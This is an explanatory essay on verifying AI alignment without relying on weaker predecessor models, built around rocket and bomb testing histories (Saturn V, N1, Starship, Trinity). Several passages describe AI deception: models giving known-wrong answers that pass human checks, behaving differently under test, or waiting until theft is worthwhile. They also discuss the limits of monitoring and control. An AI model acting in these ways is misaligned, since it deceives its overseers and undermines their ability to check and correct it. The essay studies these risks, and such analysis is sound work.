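# Can AI alignment be verified without iterating on weaker systems?

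## What it means to verify alignment, and why weaker models matter

AI alignment is the problem of building AI whose aims and behavior are the ones its developers and users intend. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind work on this problem while they train successive generations of models, each more capable than the last. They must decide whether to trust each new model, and most of their evidence comes from weaker ones. The training methods worked on those models, testing revealed their faults, and staff learned from them what tends to go wrong.

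Two companies faced versions of this decision in 2026, and neither treated the record of its earlier models as enough. OpenAI tried out a model that could work unattended on one problem for very long periods, running it inside the company, where failures would do less harm. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model failed in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited use. Anthropic acted before its next model existed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining (the long first phase of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

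### Alignment and verification

A system is aligned if its aims and conduct are those its developers and users intend, including when it could get away with something else, which is the hard part. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across most mental work. They call a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checking, even though it knows they are wrong. They use "knows" broadly enough to include a bias instilled by training. A mistake, by contrast, is harm the system causes unknowingly, as when an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They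 argue that ordinary testing works well against mistakes because there is no adversary, whereas a misaligned system may be one.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also distinguishes "goal alignment" from "value alignment". Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to do the task it is given. Value alignment is whether it acts reasonably from general principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. A coding assistant that follows instructions all day provides good evidence of goal alignment but much less evidence about value alignment, which Pachocki wants to hold whether or not the AI believes that people are supervising it.

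Verification has a settled meaning in engineering. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines it as a formal process that uses test, analysis, inspection or demonstration to confirm that a system satisfies all its specified requirements. NASA writes these requirements as "shall" statements. If a tank shall hold a certain pressure, for example, a technician can pressurize it and check the gauge. Alignment fits this definition badly because nobody has a complete list of requirements. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we think about safety and alignment* that explicit rules cannot capture every human value or intent.

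Verifying alignment therefore means, more loosely, gaining justified confidence that a system is aligned before relying on it. Proof and testing can both provide this confidence, which comes in degrees. A developer can set out the grounds for it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The easiest safety case to make is that a model lacks the ability to do the harm in question. Shah and colleagues propose this argument as one way to rule out misuse by people. It no longer holds once a stronger model gains the ability. If no outside safeguard can contain the harm, the safety case then has to rest on what the model would do with the ability, which depends on its alignment.

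### Testing, and the edge of the tested range

Engineers can test parts of a new machine first or test the whole machine from the start. The second approach, called all-up testing, runs the complete system in its final form from the first flight or first use. NASA tested the Saturn V Moon rocket this way, with every stage live. The older practice, as NASA (2023) describes it in its Apollo chronology, would have put dummy stages and a dummy spacecraft on top. One reason for all-up testing was that flights with dummies could give misleading results. According to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a rocket with water ballast in place of the upper stages would have been much shorter than the real one, with different aerodynamics.

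In incremental testing, a team adds one new element or harder condition at a time and tests after each addition. NASA is testing the X-59, its experimental jet for quiet supersonic flight, this way. Over several months, pilots fly the aircraft faster and higher, a process NASA (2026) calls envelope expansion.

A system's tested range is the set of conditions under which it has worked so far. According to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026), the X-59 jet had flown nine times by 28 April 2026 and had reached about 43,000 feet and about Mach 0.95. Its tested range at that point stopped just short of the supersonic speeds it was built for. NASA (2026) reports that it had flown supersonic by 10 June and made its 25th flight on 21 August. The nine subsonic flights could not by themselves show how the jet would behave above Mach 1. But each flight also gave the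 team data to check its models and predictions (NASA, 2026). A model that has passed many such checks gives some reason to trust its predictions slightly beyond the tested range.

How much reason we have to trust a theory outside the range where it was tested depends on how far outside we go. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known pessimists about AI, use Newtonian mechanics as a warning in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Newton's laws had been tested over an enormous range and worked extremely well within it. They fail at speeds close to that of light, and the early signs of this were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

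A critical try is the first use of a system whose failure would be both catastrophic and impossible to correct. A test pilot who finds the edge of the tested range can often slow down and land, but a critical try offers no such retreat. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), points out that the idea is less exotic than it sounds. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water relies on the assumption that it contains no deadly poison, and will not learn from being wrong. People don't worry about this because the assumption is almost certainly true. A critical try is frightening when there is a real chance of failure and no good way to find out beforehand. Carlsmith adds that developers may not recognize the critical try when it comes. They have no equivalent of the X-59's airspeed reading to show when a model becomes able to do irreversible harm.

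### Three activities under one name

People who argue about whether safety requires "iteration" often have different activities in mind.

Rocket engineers can improve parts on the ground. They fire an engine on a stand, or take a whole vehicle through a countdown without launching it. These are ground tests, which test a part or a whole system under simulated conditions before real use. The AI counterpart is running a model in a sealed computer environment, on invented tasks, to see what it does.

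Another method is to test under real conditions, but with an incomplete system or one whose freedom is limited. For example, a rocket flies with only its lowest stage live, or an AI company lets a few employees use a new model for a few kinds of work while monitoring it.

Engineers can also learn from earlier complete systems, such as a rocket that flew its missions or an AI model that millions of people used. A weaker model here means an earlier or smaller AI model whose failures people can survive and correct.

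Apollo dropped one of these activities and kept the others. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, NASA chose all-up testing over adding stages gradually across successive flights. But the decision rested partly on four successful flights of the smaller Saturn I, and the launch site went through checkout tests with a facility vehicle before the first Saturn V flew. Apollo is therefore decent evidence that a program can skip flights of the parts, but poor evidence that it can do without predecessors.

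By contrast, OpenAI discovered new failures in its long-running model without using a weaker system. Tests the company had developed on earlier models missed these failures, and a restricted deployment of the strong model itself exposed them. This discovery depended on the failures being survivable, which they would not be on a critical try.

The dispute over AI is mostly about whether a developer with good ground tests and cautious deployment could do without a series of earlier, weaker complete systems, and whether lessons from such a series hold for the next model. Carry-over is the degree to which a result found on a weaker model holds for a stronger one. The series would be very valuable if carry-over were high, but if it were low, a long and successful series could do harm by making people confident for the wrong reasons.

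### The default plan, and the doubt about its last step

The large laboratories experiment on their strongest models, correct what goes wrong, and then use the corrected models to help align the next ones, a practice known as bootstrapping. The hand-off is the point in this process at which people let AI systems do most alignment research and judge its results. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building a system aligned well enough to help solve all the other alignment problems. Pachocki still puts an automated AI researcher, and "iterating with it on the alignment problem", at the top of the company's priorities. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues more modestly that, even if developers cannot solve alignment outright for early AGI, they can prepare to catch a misaligned model and fix it.

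The plan depends on the steps being small. Shah and colleagues call this assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that gradual increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general capability. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, since AI may come to accelerate AI research. But they say a major unforeseen problem would be very likely if developers went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete. OpenAI reasons in much the same way in its post *How we think about safety and alignment*, which calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, criticized the post because he thought it tilted OpenAI toward releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger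 (Fortune, 2025). His complaint concerns the burden of proof. A clean record on weaker models counts for much less if a developer must show that the next model is safe than if it needs only an absence of proof that the model is dangerous.

Some critics hold that the last step differs in kind, however small the earlier ones were. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that any theory of how to survive artificial superintelligence (ASI) must generalize from experiments that people were able to survive, and that those experiments differ from the real case precisely because they were safe. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust that person with a billion, since the borrower can work out which sum is worth stealing. One reader commented on the essay that the disagreement is really about how much carries over from the safe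 experiments, and that the argument does not establish the amount. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but it does not give the developer an estimate of that amount either.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Case histories from engineering can show that something is possible. One complete rocket that worked on its first flight shows that this can happen, and a well-documented failure can show exactly how engineers drew the wrong conclusions from an earlier version. Case histories cannot show how often either happens, because people remember and write up the striking cases. Rockets also do not change their behavior because someone is testing them, as an AI model might, and Yudkowsky argues that space engineers understood the conditions of spaceflight far better than anyone understands the workings of current AI models. If he is right, engineering's successes are weaker evidence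 about AI than its failures are.

Statistics on first attempts give a frequency only for the kind of thing counted. We have no record of earlier first uses of AI that could overpower its makers, so any rate has to come from rockets, reactors or software, and the answer can depend on which of these we choose. Counts of successful tests have the same limit. A thousand trials without a failure support a firm bound on the failure rate only if the next use resembles the trials.

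Argument requires no dangerous experiment. It can expose the assumption a plan depends on, such as approximate continuity, and separate claims that people conflate. Carlsmith, for example, separates the claim that developers must get a critical try right from the claim that they cannot learn enough for it in comparable settings with lower stakes. People got the Moon landing right the first time by working in such settings first. But argument is weak at estimating quantities, including how much of what developers learn from weaker models carries over to stronger ones.

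Experiments come closest to measuring how well findings carry over from weaker models to stronger ones. A researcher can apply the same method to a weaker model and a stronger one, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the result holds. But both models are ones that people can safely study, so the experiment measures carry-over only within the tested range. Yudkowsky and Soares point out a related weakness in tests that give a model a fake opportunity to seize power, which is that any model that falls for the test is one researchers could still fool.

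Observing deployed models shows how they behave in real conditions and reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI learned this from its long-running model and concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. However, comparisons between deployed models are not controlled. Successive models differ in size, training data, safeguards and tasks at once, so an improvement from one to the next rarely has a single clear cause. Good behavior in deployment is also hard to interpret when the model had no chance to do serious harm or was under constant monitoring.

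Direct checks would examine the strong model itself, by reading its written reasoning, inspecting its internal activity or proving something about its behavior. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists how well developers can look inside a model among the factors that determine whether they lose control of it. A check that worked completely would make weaker predecessors unnecessary for verification. Present checks fall well short. Pachocki writes that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize to new situations, and that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on monitoring written reasoning. Researchers also have to learn how to interpret the results of these checks, mostly by using models they already have. A tool for looking inside a model may let them stop relying on the weaker model's behavior, but they would still have to trust that the tool works on its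 successor.

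## Testing whole rockets at once, from Minuteman to Starship

The Moon program took the idea of all-up testing from the Minuteman, a three-stage nuclear missile. The US Air Force first flew the Minuteman in February 1961 with every stage live, and the flight succeeded. Some later flights failed, including the first attempt to launch from an underground silo that August, which ended in an explosion. George Mueller, then a vice president at one of the Air Force's engineering contractors, was still confident that the method would save Apollo months of delay and a great deal of money. In 1963 NASA put him in charge of human spaceflight.

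Mueller's *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), a memo of 31 October to the three NASA centers responsible for Apollo, called for flights of complete vehicles as early as possible. The first Saturn V and the first Saturn IB, a smaller rocket, would fly with all stages live and carry complete spacecraft. On the first two Saturn V flights, the spacecraft would also re-enter the atmosphere as fast as it would when returning from the Moon. Mueller phrased this as a proposal and gave the center directors eleven days to comment. In the memo, he gave schedule and budget as his reasons and did not argue that flying everything at once would reveal more about the rocket.

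That argument came up in Huntsville, Alabama, where Wernher von Braun's engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center were designing the Saturn V. Von Braun tells the story in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, though he dates Mueller's visit to 1964, probably by mistake given the date of the memo. His team had learned from painful experience to make no more than one major change between flights, and the idea sounded reckless to them. Mueller answered that a rocket carrying water ballast has a misleading shape. The engineers could correct the shape by filling full-size tanks with liquid hydrogen instead, but then they would have built much of a working stage and might as well fire it. The same reasoning applies well beyond rockets. If removing a component changes how the rest behaves, a test without it doesn't show how the complete system will behave. A more faithful stand-in reduces this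 problem but saves less money.

Von Braun also recalls that under the older approach, NASA had planned on about twenty rockets. At least ten would fly without a crew, and the first landing might come on flight 17. Mueller's official schedule cut the uncrewed flights to six. By November 1967, according to NASA, the plan was down to three uncrewed flights, with a landing on the ninth Saturn V or later.

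| | Uncrewed Saturn V flights before the first crew | Saturn V flight that makes the first landing |
|---|---|---|
| Plans before Mueller | At least 10 | Perhaps the 17th |
| Mueller's schedule, October 1963 | 6 | Not specified |
| NASA's plan, November 1967 | 3 | 9th or later |
| What NASA flew | 2 | 6th |

All-up testing explains only part of this compression. The rest came from dropping planned flights, usually because an earlier flight had gone well, but in one case after an earlier flight had gone badly.

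### What NASA tested before the first flight

NASA tested the Saturn V's parts extensively on the ground before the whole rocket first flew on 9 November 1967. Marshall built a stand that could hold down the first stage while all five engines fired at their full combined thrust of 7.5 million pounds. Engineers also simulated the whole three-stage flight electronically, adding problems such as a high-altitude jet stream or the sudden loss of a second-stage engine. Another facility let them run all the major subsystems together while filling, pressurizing and venting replica propellant tanks.

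Engineers tested each part in conditions somewhat harsher than they expected in flight and gave it a reliability figure. Von Braun's example is 0.9999998, or one failure in five million. They multiplied the figures for all the parts, and the result had to stay above 0.99 for the whole rocket. If every part were as reliable as von Braun's example, the rocket could have about 50,000 essential parts and still meet the target. But the multiplication is valid only if parts fail independently, and a design flaw in one type of part is present in every copy. The figures also assume that engineers correctly identified the conditions each part would work in, and Apollo 6 violated both assumptions.

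NASA had earlier rockets to learn from as well. It flew ten Saturn I rockets between 1961 and 1965, the early ones with a live first stage and dummy upper stages, and three uncrewed Saturn IBs in 1966. The upper stage of the Saturn IB was a version of the Saturn V's third stage, so that stage had already been to space. Apollo 4, the first Saturn V flight, tried many things for the first time, but far from everything. *Moonport* lists the new things as the first and second stages, a restart of the third-stage engine in orbit, re-entry at the speed of a lunar return, and the launch complex.

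NASA's *55 Years Ago*, an anniversary article on the flight, describes a practice countdown that was expected to take six days but took more than two weeks. Among other problems, the launch team had to replace malfunctioning fuel cells in the spacecraft. The real countdown went fairly smoothly, which NASA credits to what the team had learned.

### One success, then a failure

All three stages of Apollo 4 fired as planned, and the third-stage engine restarted on time after two orbits. The capsule hit the atmosphere at almost 25,000 miles per hour and came down twelve miles from its target, with the cabin still cool enough for a crew. The only large part missing was the lunar module, the craft that would land on the Moon. The rocket carried a test article in its place to record loads and vibration.

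NASA launched the second Saturn V, Apollo 6, on 4 April 1968, and *Moonport* describes the result as "a sea of troubles". About 110 seconds after liftoff the rocket began to shake along its length, and it kept shaking for half a minute. Engineers call this pogo, after the pogo stick. Mueller later explained to Congress that the thrust of any engine fluctuates slightly, and that the rocket's structure and the pipe that feeds the engine each have a natural frequency. When these frequencies interact, small fluctuations can build into a violent oscillation.

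Analysts had studied pogo at length before the first flight and concluded that they could suppress it by keeping the frequencies apart. On Apollo 4 the effect was minor. But the investigation after Apollo 6 found that two of the five first-stage engines had ended up tuned to the same frequency, which magnified the shaking. This small difference between two copies of the same rocket made a tolerable vibration unacceptable, and the engineers could not have told from the clean first flight how close they were to trouble.

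The rest of the flight went worse. More than three square meters of outer skin flaked off the section that would house the lunar module, probably because air and moisture trapped inside the panels had expanded in the heat. One of the second stage's five engines shut down, and another followed two seconds later. The second engine was apparently fine, but someone had crossed the wires, so a shutdown command meant for the failing engine stopped its neighbor. The control system kept the rocket stable on the three remaining engines, which burned for almost a minute longer than planned, and the spacecraft reached orbit. Then the third-stage engine failed to restart, which it would need to do on a lunar mission to send the crew toward the Moon.

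At the launch site, Mueller called the mission a success on balance, but he later conceded that NASA would have to define it as a failure.

### The flaw that ground firings could not show

The first engine to fail on the second stage and the engine that would not restart on the third had the same defect. In each, a flexible section called a bellows ruptured in the small fuel line to the igniter. NASA's *50 Years Ago*, an article on the decision to put a crew on the next rocket, explains why firing the engines on the ground had never exposed the problem. The propellant was so cold that frost formed on the line and protected the bellows from vibration. No frost forms in a vacuum, so in space the bare bellows shook until it cracked. When Rocketdyne, which built the engines, tested eight of the lines in a vacuum, the bellows failed in all eight.

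The line failed in all eight tests, so it was close to certain to break under those conditions. It had held up on the ground because of a layer of ice that nobody had thought of as part of the test. Any number of further firings in air would have made the engineers more confident without revealing the problem with the bellows. Flights could miss it too. Ten engines of the same type had already run in space without this failure, six of them on Apollo 4. NASA's rule of testing parts in conditions harsher than flight did not help, because the engineers first had to know which conditions to make harsher.

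The episode also shows ground testing working well, though engineers needed the flight to know what to look for. Once the flight data pointed to the igniter line, they reproduced the failure on the ground, removed the bellows from the design and tested the new line in a vacuum, without needing another flight to check the repair.

That is roughly how NASA justified its next decision. On 24 April 1968, less than three weeks after Apollo 6, program director Samuel Phillips recommended putting astronauts on the third Saturn V instead of flying it without a crew as planned. He believed that engineers understood what had gone wrong and could fix it in time. NASA's administrator, James Webb, approved the recommendation three days later, on the condition that the rocket would carry a dummy spacecraft and no crew if they could not.

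More than a thousand engineers from government and industry worked on pogo. They separated the frequencies and put helium into cavities in the liquid-oxygen lines to act as a shock absorber. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago* article on the repair, they built mathematical models from data on previous flights, checked the models with tests, and then fired first stages on the ground with the helium system installed. Workers at the launch site took apart the third Saturn V, which they had already stacked, and shipped its second stage back to Mississippi for inspection, changes and more testing. In August NASA successfully fired a first stage with the pogo fix and a second stage with the new fuel lines.

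In a 1963 memo, Mueller had asked for two successful flights before a crew flew. NASA had one success and one failure, and had not tested the repairs in flight, when it sent Apollo 8's crew to lunar orbit in December 1968. The mission's success does not prove that the odds were good, but NASA had reasons for its decision. Engineers had traced each serious fault to a physical cause that they could test on the ground, and von Braun argued that a crew would have survived even Apollo 6, though according to NASA's article on the pogo repair, the vibration might have injured them.

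NASA relied on understanding the failure instead of flying another test, which is probably the most encouraging part of Apollo for anyone hoping to verify a system without a long series of trials. AI developers cannot yet do this reliably. Pachocki admits that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, so a developer who trains away a bad behavior usually cannot identify its cause, as NASA did with the cracked bellows, and show that it is gone.

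### The N1

The Soviet Union built a Moon rocket of comparable size, the N1, and also flew it with all its stages live from the start. It failed on all four of its flights, between 1969 and 1972.

The first stage of the Soviet N1 moon rocket had thirty engines. Engineers never fired all thirty together before a launch, because they had no stand for the complete stage. They also could not fire each engine before installing it, because explosive charges operated the propellant valves, which worked only once. Instead, they fired a sample from each batch of engines and, if the sample passed, accepted the rest without firing them. Sampling can catch a fault common to the whole batch, but it can easily miss a fault in one engine, and it cannot show how thirty engines affect each other.

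The first flight, on 21 February 1969, lasted about three minutes from liftoff to impact. RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight* reconstructs it. The rocket's monitoring system, KORD, measured the condition of every engine and shut down any that seemed about to explode. A third of a second after liftoff, explosive valves fired and caused electrical interference in KORD's wiring. The system registered this as a pump spinning too fast and shut down a healthy engine, along with the engine opposite it to keep the thrust balanced. The rocket could fly with four engines out, so it kept climbing. But vibration had begun breaking small pipes in the tail. One of them sprayed kerosene, which caught fire 55 seconds into the flight. The fire burned through the insulation on power cables that ran beside KORD's cables, stray current entered the system, and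 at 68.7 seconds KORD shut down all 28 remaining engines.

Much of this account comes from *Rockets and People* (Chertok, 2011), a memoir by Boris Chertok, the engineer responsible for KORD. He warns that he is not a scholarly historian and that any memoir is subjective. He is fairly credible when he blames KORD, since it was his own system. Other investigators traced the root cause to the engines, whose vibration had broken the pipes.

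The second N1 had barely left the ground in July 1969 when an oxygen pump in one engine exploded. KORD shut down nearly all the other engines, and the rocket fell back and wrecked the launch pad. Investigators blamed debris in the pump, but the engine's designers disputed this. The third began to roll soon after liftoff in June 1971. Exhaust from the thirty engines had interacted with the surrounding air in a way nobody had predicted, and the steering system was too weak to stop the roll. The fourth, in November 1972, flew for 107 seconds and nearly completed the first-stage burn. It broke up shortly after a planned shutdown of the six central engines. Proposed explanations include a pressure surge in the propellant lines and an exploding pump, but the rocket's designers and the engine's designers never agreed on the cause.

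Better ground testing would probably have given the N1 a much better first flight without preventing all the later failures. A full firing of the first stage would very likely have revealed the interference and the broken pipes that doomed the first flight, and it might have revealed the pressure surge that may have doomed the fourth. Firing every engine before use could have caught a bad pump, but not debris that got in afterwards. No test stand would have revealed the roll, because it came from airflow around a moving rocket.

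The program also set aside a warning. Before the first launch, the Soviet space industry's main research institute estimated the chance of success from the failure records of 30 earlier Soviet missiles and launchers. The estimate was barely above 1 percent, or 16 percent on the most optimistic assumptions. The institute's head, Yuri Mozhorin, thought it would be political suicide to present such figures. He ordered a new calculation that left out failures due to poor quality control and operating errors, which gave 67 percent. Even that figure alarmed the launch commission. Nikolai Pilyugin, the head of flight control development, then proposed ignoring the historical record and relying on personal assurances from the managers in charge of each system. Most of the commission agreed, which left the launch without what would now be called a safety case. The launch did not require signatures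 from the test officers who had run the final checks and knew of unsolved problems.

There are other strong explanations for the N1's failure. RussianSpaceWeb describes a project short of money from early on, and so short of staff that a military school graduated its cadets two months early to fill posts at the launch site. The rocket's digital computer was not ready for the first flight, so engineers installed a makeshift analog system. In *Challenge to Apollo*, a history of the Soviet program published by NASA, Asif Siddiqi emphasizes divided effort. In 1965 Sergei Korolev, who led the N1's design bureau, urged the government to concentrate on the N1 and end a rival bureau's lunar work. The government instead approved a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon on the rival's rocket. Siddiqi compares this to NASA running one lunar program on the Saturn IB and another on the Saturn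 V. The arrangement made some technical sense, because the smaller project would test a stage that the landing mission also needed, but it split scarce resources.

Lack of money and lack of testing are hard to separate as explanations, because a poorly funded program is likely to go without an expensive test stand. Haste is a weaker explanation, since NASA was also in a hurry and adopted all-up testing for that reason. The N1's thirty engines gave it more ways to fail, and KORD's wiring let one local fault reach all of them. But a large number of engines does not by itself make a rocket unworkable, since SpaceX now flies a booster with 33.

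### SLS and Starship

NASA and SpaceX take opposite approaches to failure in flight with the two giant American rockets flying in 2026. NASA intends its Space Launch System (SLS) to work the first time. SpaceX has developed Starship, a fully reusable rocket, through a long series of flights that often ended in explosions.

NASA built the SLS around engines and boosters derived from the Space Shuttle. In March 2021 engineers fired the complete core stage on a stand in Mississippi for about eight minutes, roughly as long as it burns in flight. An earlier attempt had stopped after about a minute. The first full rocket flew in November 2022 and sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon. According to NASA's article on Apollo 4, the agency had already launched an uncrewed Orion in 2014 on a different rocket, along a flight path much like Apollo 4's. The second SLS carried astronauts around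 the Moon in 2026.

This record is about as clean as all-up testing gets, but on the 2022 flight Orion's heat shield unexpectedly shed pieces of charred material. NASA's investigation found that the ground tests had heated the material more intensely than re-entry did, which made the char porous enough for gas to escape. Under the gentler heating in flight, gas built up inside the char and cracked it. As with the frost on the igniter line, the ground test was easier to pass than the real conditions in a way its designers did not see, in this case because it heated the material more.

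SpaceX flew short hops with prototypes of Starship's upper stage. In February 2023 it briefly fired 31 of the booster's 33 engines on the pad, and in April it launched the full vehicle for the first time. Several engines still failed in flight, and the rocket tumbled and blew up. More losses followed over the next three years. In May 2026 SpaceX flew a redesigned vehicle, Version 3, on Flight 12. Spaceflight Now (2026) reported that several of the booster's engines did not fire as expected after separation and that it could not reach its planned splashdown point. But the ship deployed its dummy satellites and survived re-entry. By Flight 13 in July, Scientific American's *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight* (2026) counted two successes in a row, though each flight has so many objectives that it can be called a success even if it misses some.

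Starship reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth flight. *Starship (finally) reaches orbit* (Foust, 2026) reports that one of the ship's six engines shut down during the climb, and a SpaceX commentator announced that there would be no attempt at orbit. Controllers then decided that the other engines were healthy enough and went ahead. The ship released 26 working satellites, but SpaceX brought it down after less than two orbits instead of the planned six.

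Flight 15 followed on 13 November. The launch tower was supposed to catch both stages in its mechanical arms. It had caught boosters on three earlier flights, according to Boyle's *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake* (2026). This time SpaceX diverted the booster toward the sea. Its engines had shut down too early, and it destroyed itself after its guidance system detected that it was out of position, as Inquisitr's *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time* (2026) reports. The tower caught the ship the next day, after 14 orbits. The flight lasted 22.5 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

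SpaceX tests the whole Starship rocket on every flight, but it moves only gradually to flights where a failure could do more harm. It deliberately kept all of the first 13 flights suborbital. To return to Texas, the ship has to re-enter over land, and Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said before Flight 14 that his main worry was a breakup that rained debris on people. In early August Musk had hoped to try catching the ship on Flight 14, but SpaceX put the attempt off to the next flight. By then a ship had come down precisely on target in the Indian Ocean and stayed intact in the water.

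The results so far are mixed. SpaceX has done something nobody had done before, and it has learned something from each wreck. But engines failed on Flights 12, 14 and 15, after more than three years of flying, and no Starship has yet carried a person. This is partly because SpaceX keeps changing the rocket. Version 3 had flown only four times by the middle of November, and the eleven earlier flights are evidence about a different vehicle. This is another form of the carry-over problem, since a developer who improves a system quickly also makes its test record out of date. The SLS needed far fewer flights, but it is a much less ambitious rocket, most of which NASA throws away each time, and it drew on decades of experience with Shuttle engines.

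NASA now depends on both approaches, since Starship is one of two candidates to land Artemis astronauts on the Moon. NASA flew the SLS complete on the first attempt, but in February 2026 it added a step to the missions that use the rocket by converting Artemis III, the next crewed SLS flight, into a mission to practice meeting and docking with commercial landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) puts the launch in mid-2027, and the crew will stay in Earth orbit. *NASA begins stacking rocket ahead of 2027 Artemis III astronaut launch (photos)* (Dinner, 2026) reported that booster assembly had begun by July. The first landing is now due in 2028 at the earliest, on Artemis IV. NASA will choose between the SpaceX lander and one from Blue Origin once testing shows which is the obvious choice, according to CBS News' *NASA says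 Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

### Two readings of Apollo

In debates about AI, people can cite Apollo to argue that a determined team can skip the gradual build-up and get a complete system right, or that the programme succeeded because it went step by step. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 essay published under the name Moonshot Safety, makes the second argument. It concludes that "no step was skipped" in the sequence of crewed missions: Apollo 7 tried the command module in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 orbited the Moon, Apollo 9 tried the lunar module near Earth, and Apollo 10 flew to within fifteen kilometers of the lunar surface.

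NASA's own histories contradict that sentence. Managers canceled the second uncrewed test of the lunar module because the first had gone well. They put a crew on the third Saturn V instead of flying it uncrewed. In August 1968 they changed that flight from a test of the lunar module in Earth orbit to a flight without one, which became a trip to the Moon. The essay also says NASA halted Apollo for twenty months after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967. NASA stopped only crewed flights for that long, and it launched the uncrewed Apollo 4, 5 and 6 in the meantime. The claim that the Soviets never paused is not quite right either, because almost two years separated the second and third flights of the N1.

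But the essay is right about the general pattern of the crewed missions. Each one added something difficult to what earlier crews had done, and NASA planned points where a crew could turn back. Von Braun says one reason for stopping in Earth orbit on the way to the Moon was that the crew and ground controllers could check the vehicle while getting home was still comparatively easy. NASA tested the Saturn V all at once and then made its missions harder mostly in steps, skipping a step when it thought it had learned enough, so an account that cites only the first Saturn V launch or only the progression from Apollo 7 to Apollo 11 leaves out half of the method.

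The essay proposes that AI companies also advance in steps, with fixed safety criteria at each level of capability, an independent body that can stop a company from moving up, and at least sixty business days for outside evaluators to examine a new model. These proposals don't depend on the claim that NASA never skipped a step. But the essay doesn't address when a developer can justifiably skip one, a question the real history raises. Phillips had a diagnosis, ground tests that could check the repair, and a plan to fly without a crew if the repair failed. A company that wanted to shorten its testing because an earlier model had done well would need something comparable.

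An uncrewed Saturn V flight was a fair test of a crewed one, because taking the crew off removed most of the harm a failure could do and hardly changed the rocket. Restricting a powerful AI model also limits the harm it can do, but the model may behave differently because of the restrictions, so the test may not show how it would behave without them.

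## When earlier tests predicted the first full use and when they misled

Ground firings had missed the flaw in the Saturn V's igniter line. Other teams have also had to decide how far to trust earlier tests just before using a complete system for the first time. Five cases between 1940 and 1996 include both correct and mistaken judgments: a pair of atomic bombs, the Space Shuttle, a European rocket, a hydrogen bomb test and a series of suspension bridges.

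### The atomic bombs of 1945

Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, built two types of atomic bomb and decided that only one needed a full test. Little Boy, which used uranium, had not been fully tested when it exploded over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Fat Man, which used plutonium, exploded over Nagasaki three days later. The laboratory had set off a device of the same type in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in the Trinity test.

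Carr's *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (2020) explains that Los Alamos had tested every component of the bomb. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023) adds that the program ran many tests on nearly complete bombs without the nuclear material. Little Boy had not produced a full nuclear explosion before its use in August 1945. Separate experiments had examined the physics of the reaction, and a retired Los Alamos physicist whom Carr consulted regards them as the final verification that the bomb would work.

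Carr, a historian at the laboratory, overstates the case in calling Little Boy's success "a mathematical certainty". Even if the calculations were right, a faulty part could have made the bomb fail, and one success cannot show whether the outcome was certain or just likely. The National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons* says field tests of a prototype eased doubts about the design, which means the design had been in doubt before those tests.

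The laboratory also had a practical reason to skip the test. One Little Boy used all the purified uranium available, so a test would have left no bomb for combat. Because confidence and scarcity both favored skipping the test, the decision doesn't show how sure the scientists would have needed to be if they had had uranium to spare. Still, they were confident early. The laboratory froze the design in February 1945 and saw no need for a test before combat, according to a history from the US Department of Energy's Office of Scientific and Technical Information.

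Nobody had comparable confidence in Fat Man. *Los Alamos*, a history of the laboratory's first years, dates the decision to test it fully to late 1943, and explains that the method was very far from any existing practice. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed Trinity, gave another reason in a 1945 report that Carr quotes. He wrote that if the first trial took place over enemy territory and failed, the United States would lose the element of surprise and might hand the enemy a large amount of recoverable nuclear material. But a failed Little Boy would have had much the same consequences, so this doesn't explain why only Fat Man got a full test. The reasons for that were the shortage of uranium and the fact that the scientists thought they understood Little Boy but knew they did not understand Fat Man well enough.

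The laboratory had also seen a design fail when the material changed. It had first planned to use Little Boy's method with plutonium as well, in a bomb called Thin Man. The two bombs were similar on paper, but the method proved unworkable with plutonium, and the laboratory abandoned Thin Man.

Since Trinity succeeded, Fat Man would probably have worked without it. Nobody had good grounds for saying so beforehand.

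### The Space Shuttle's first flight

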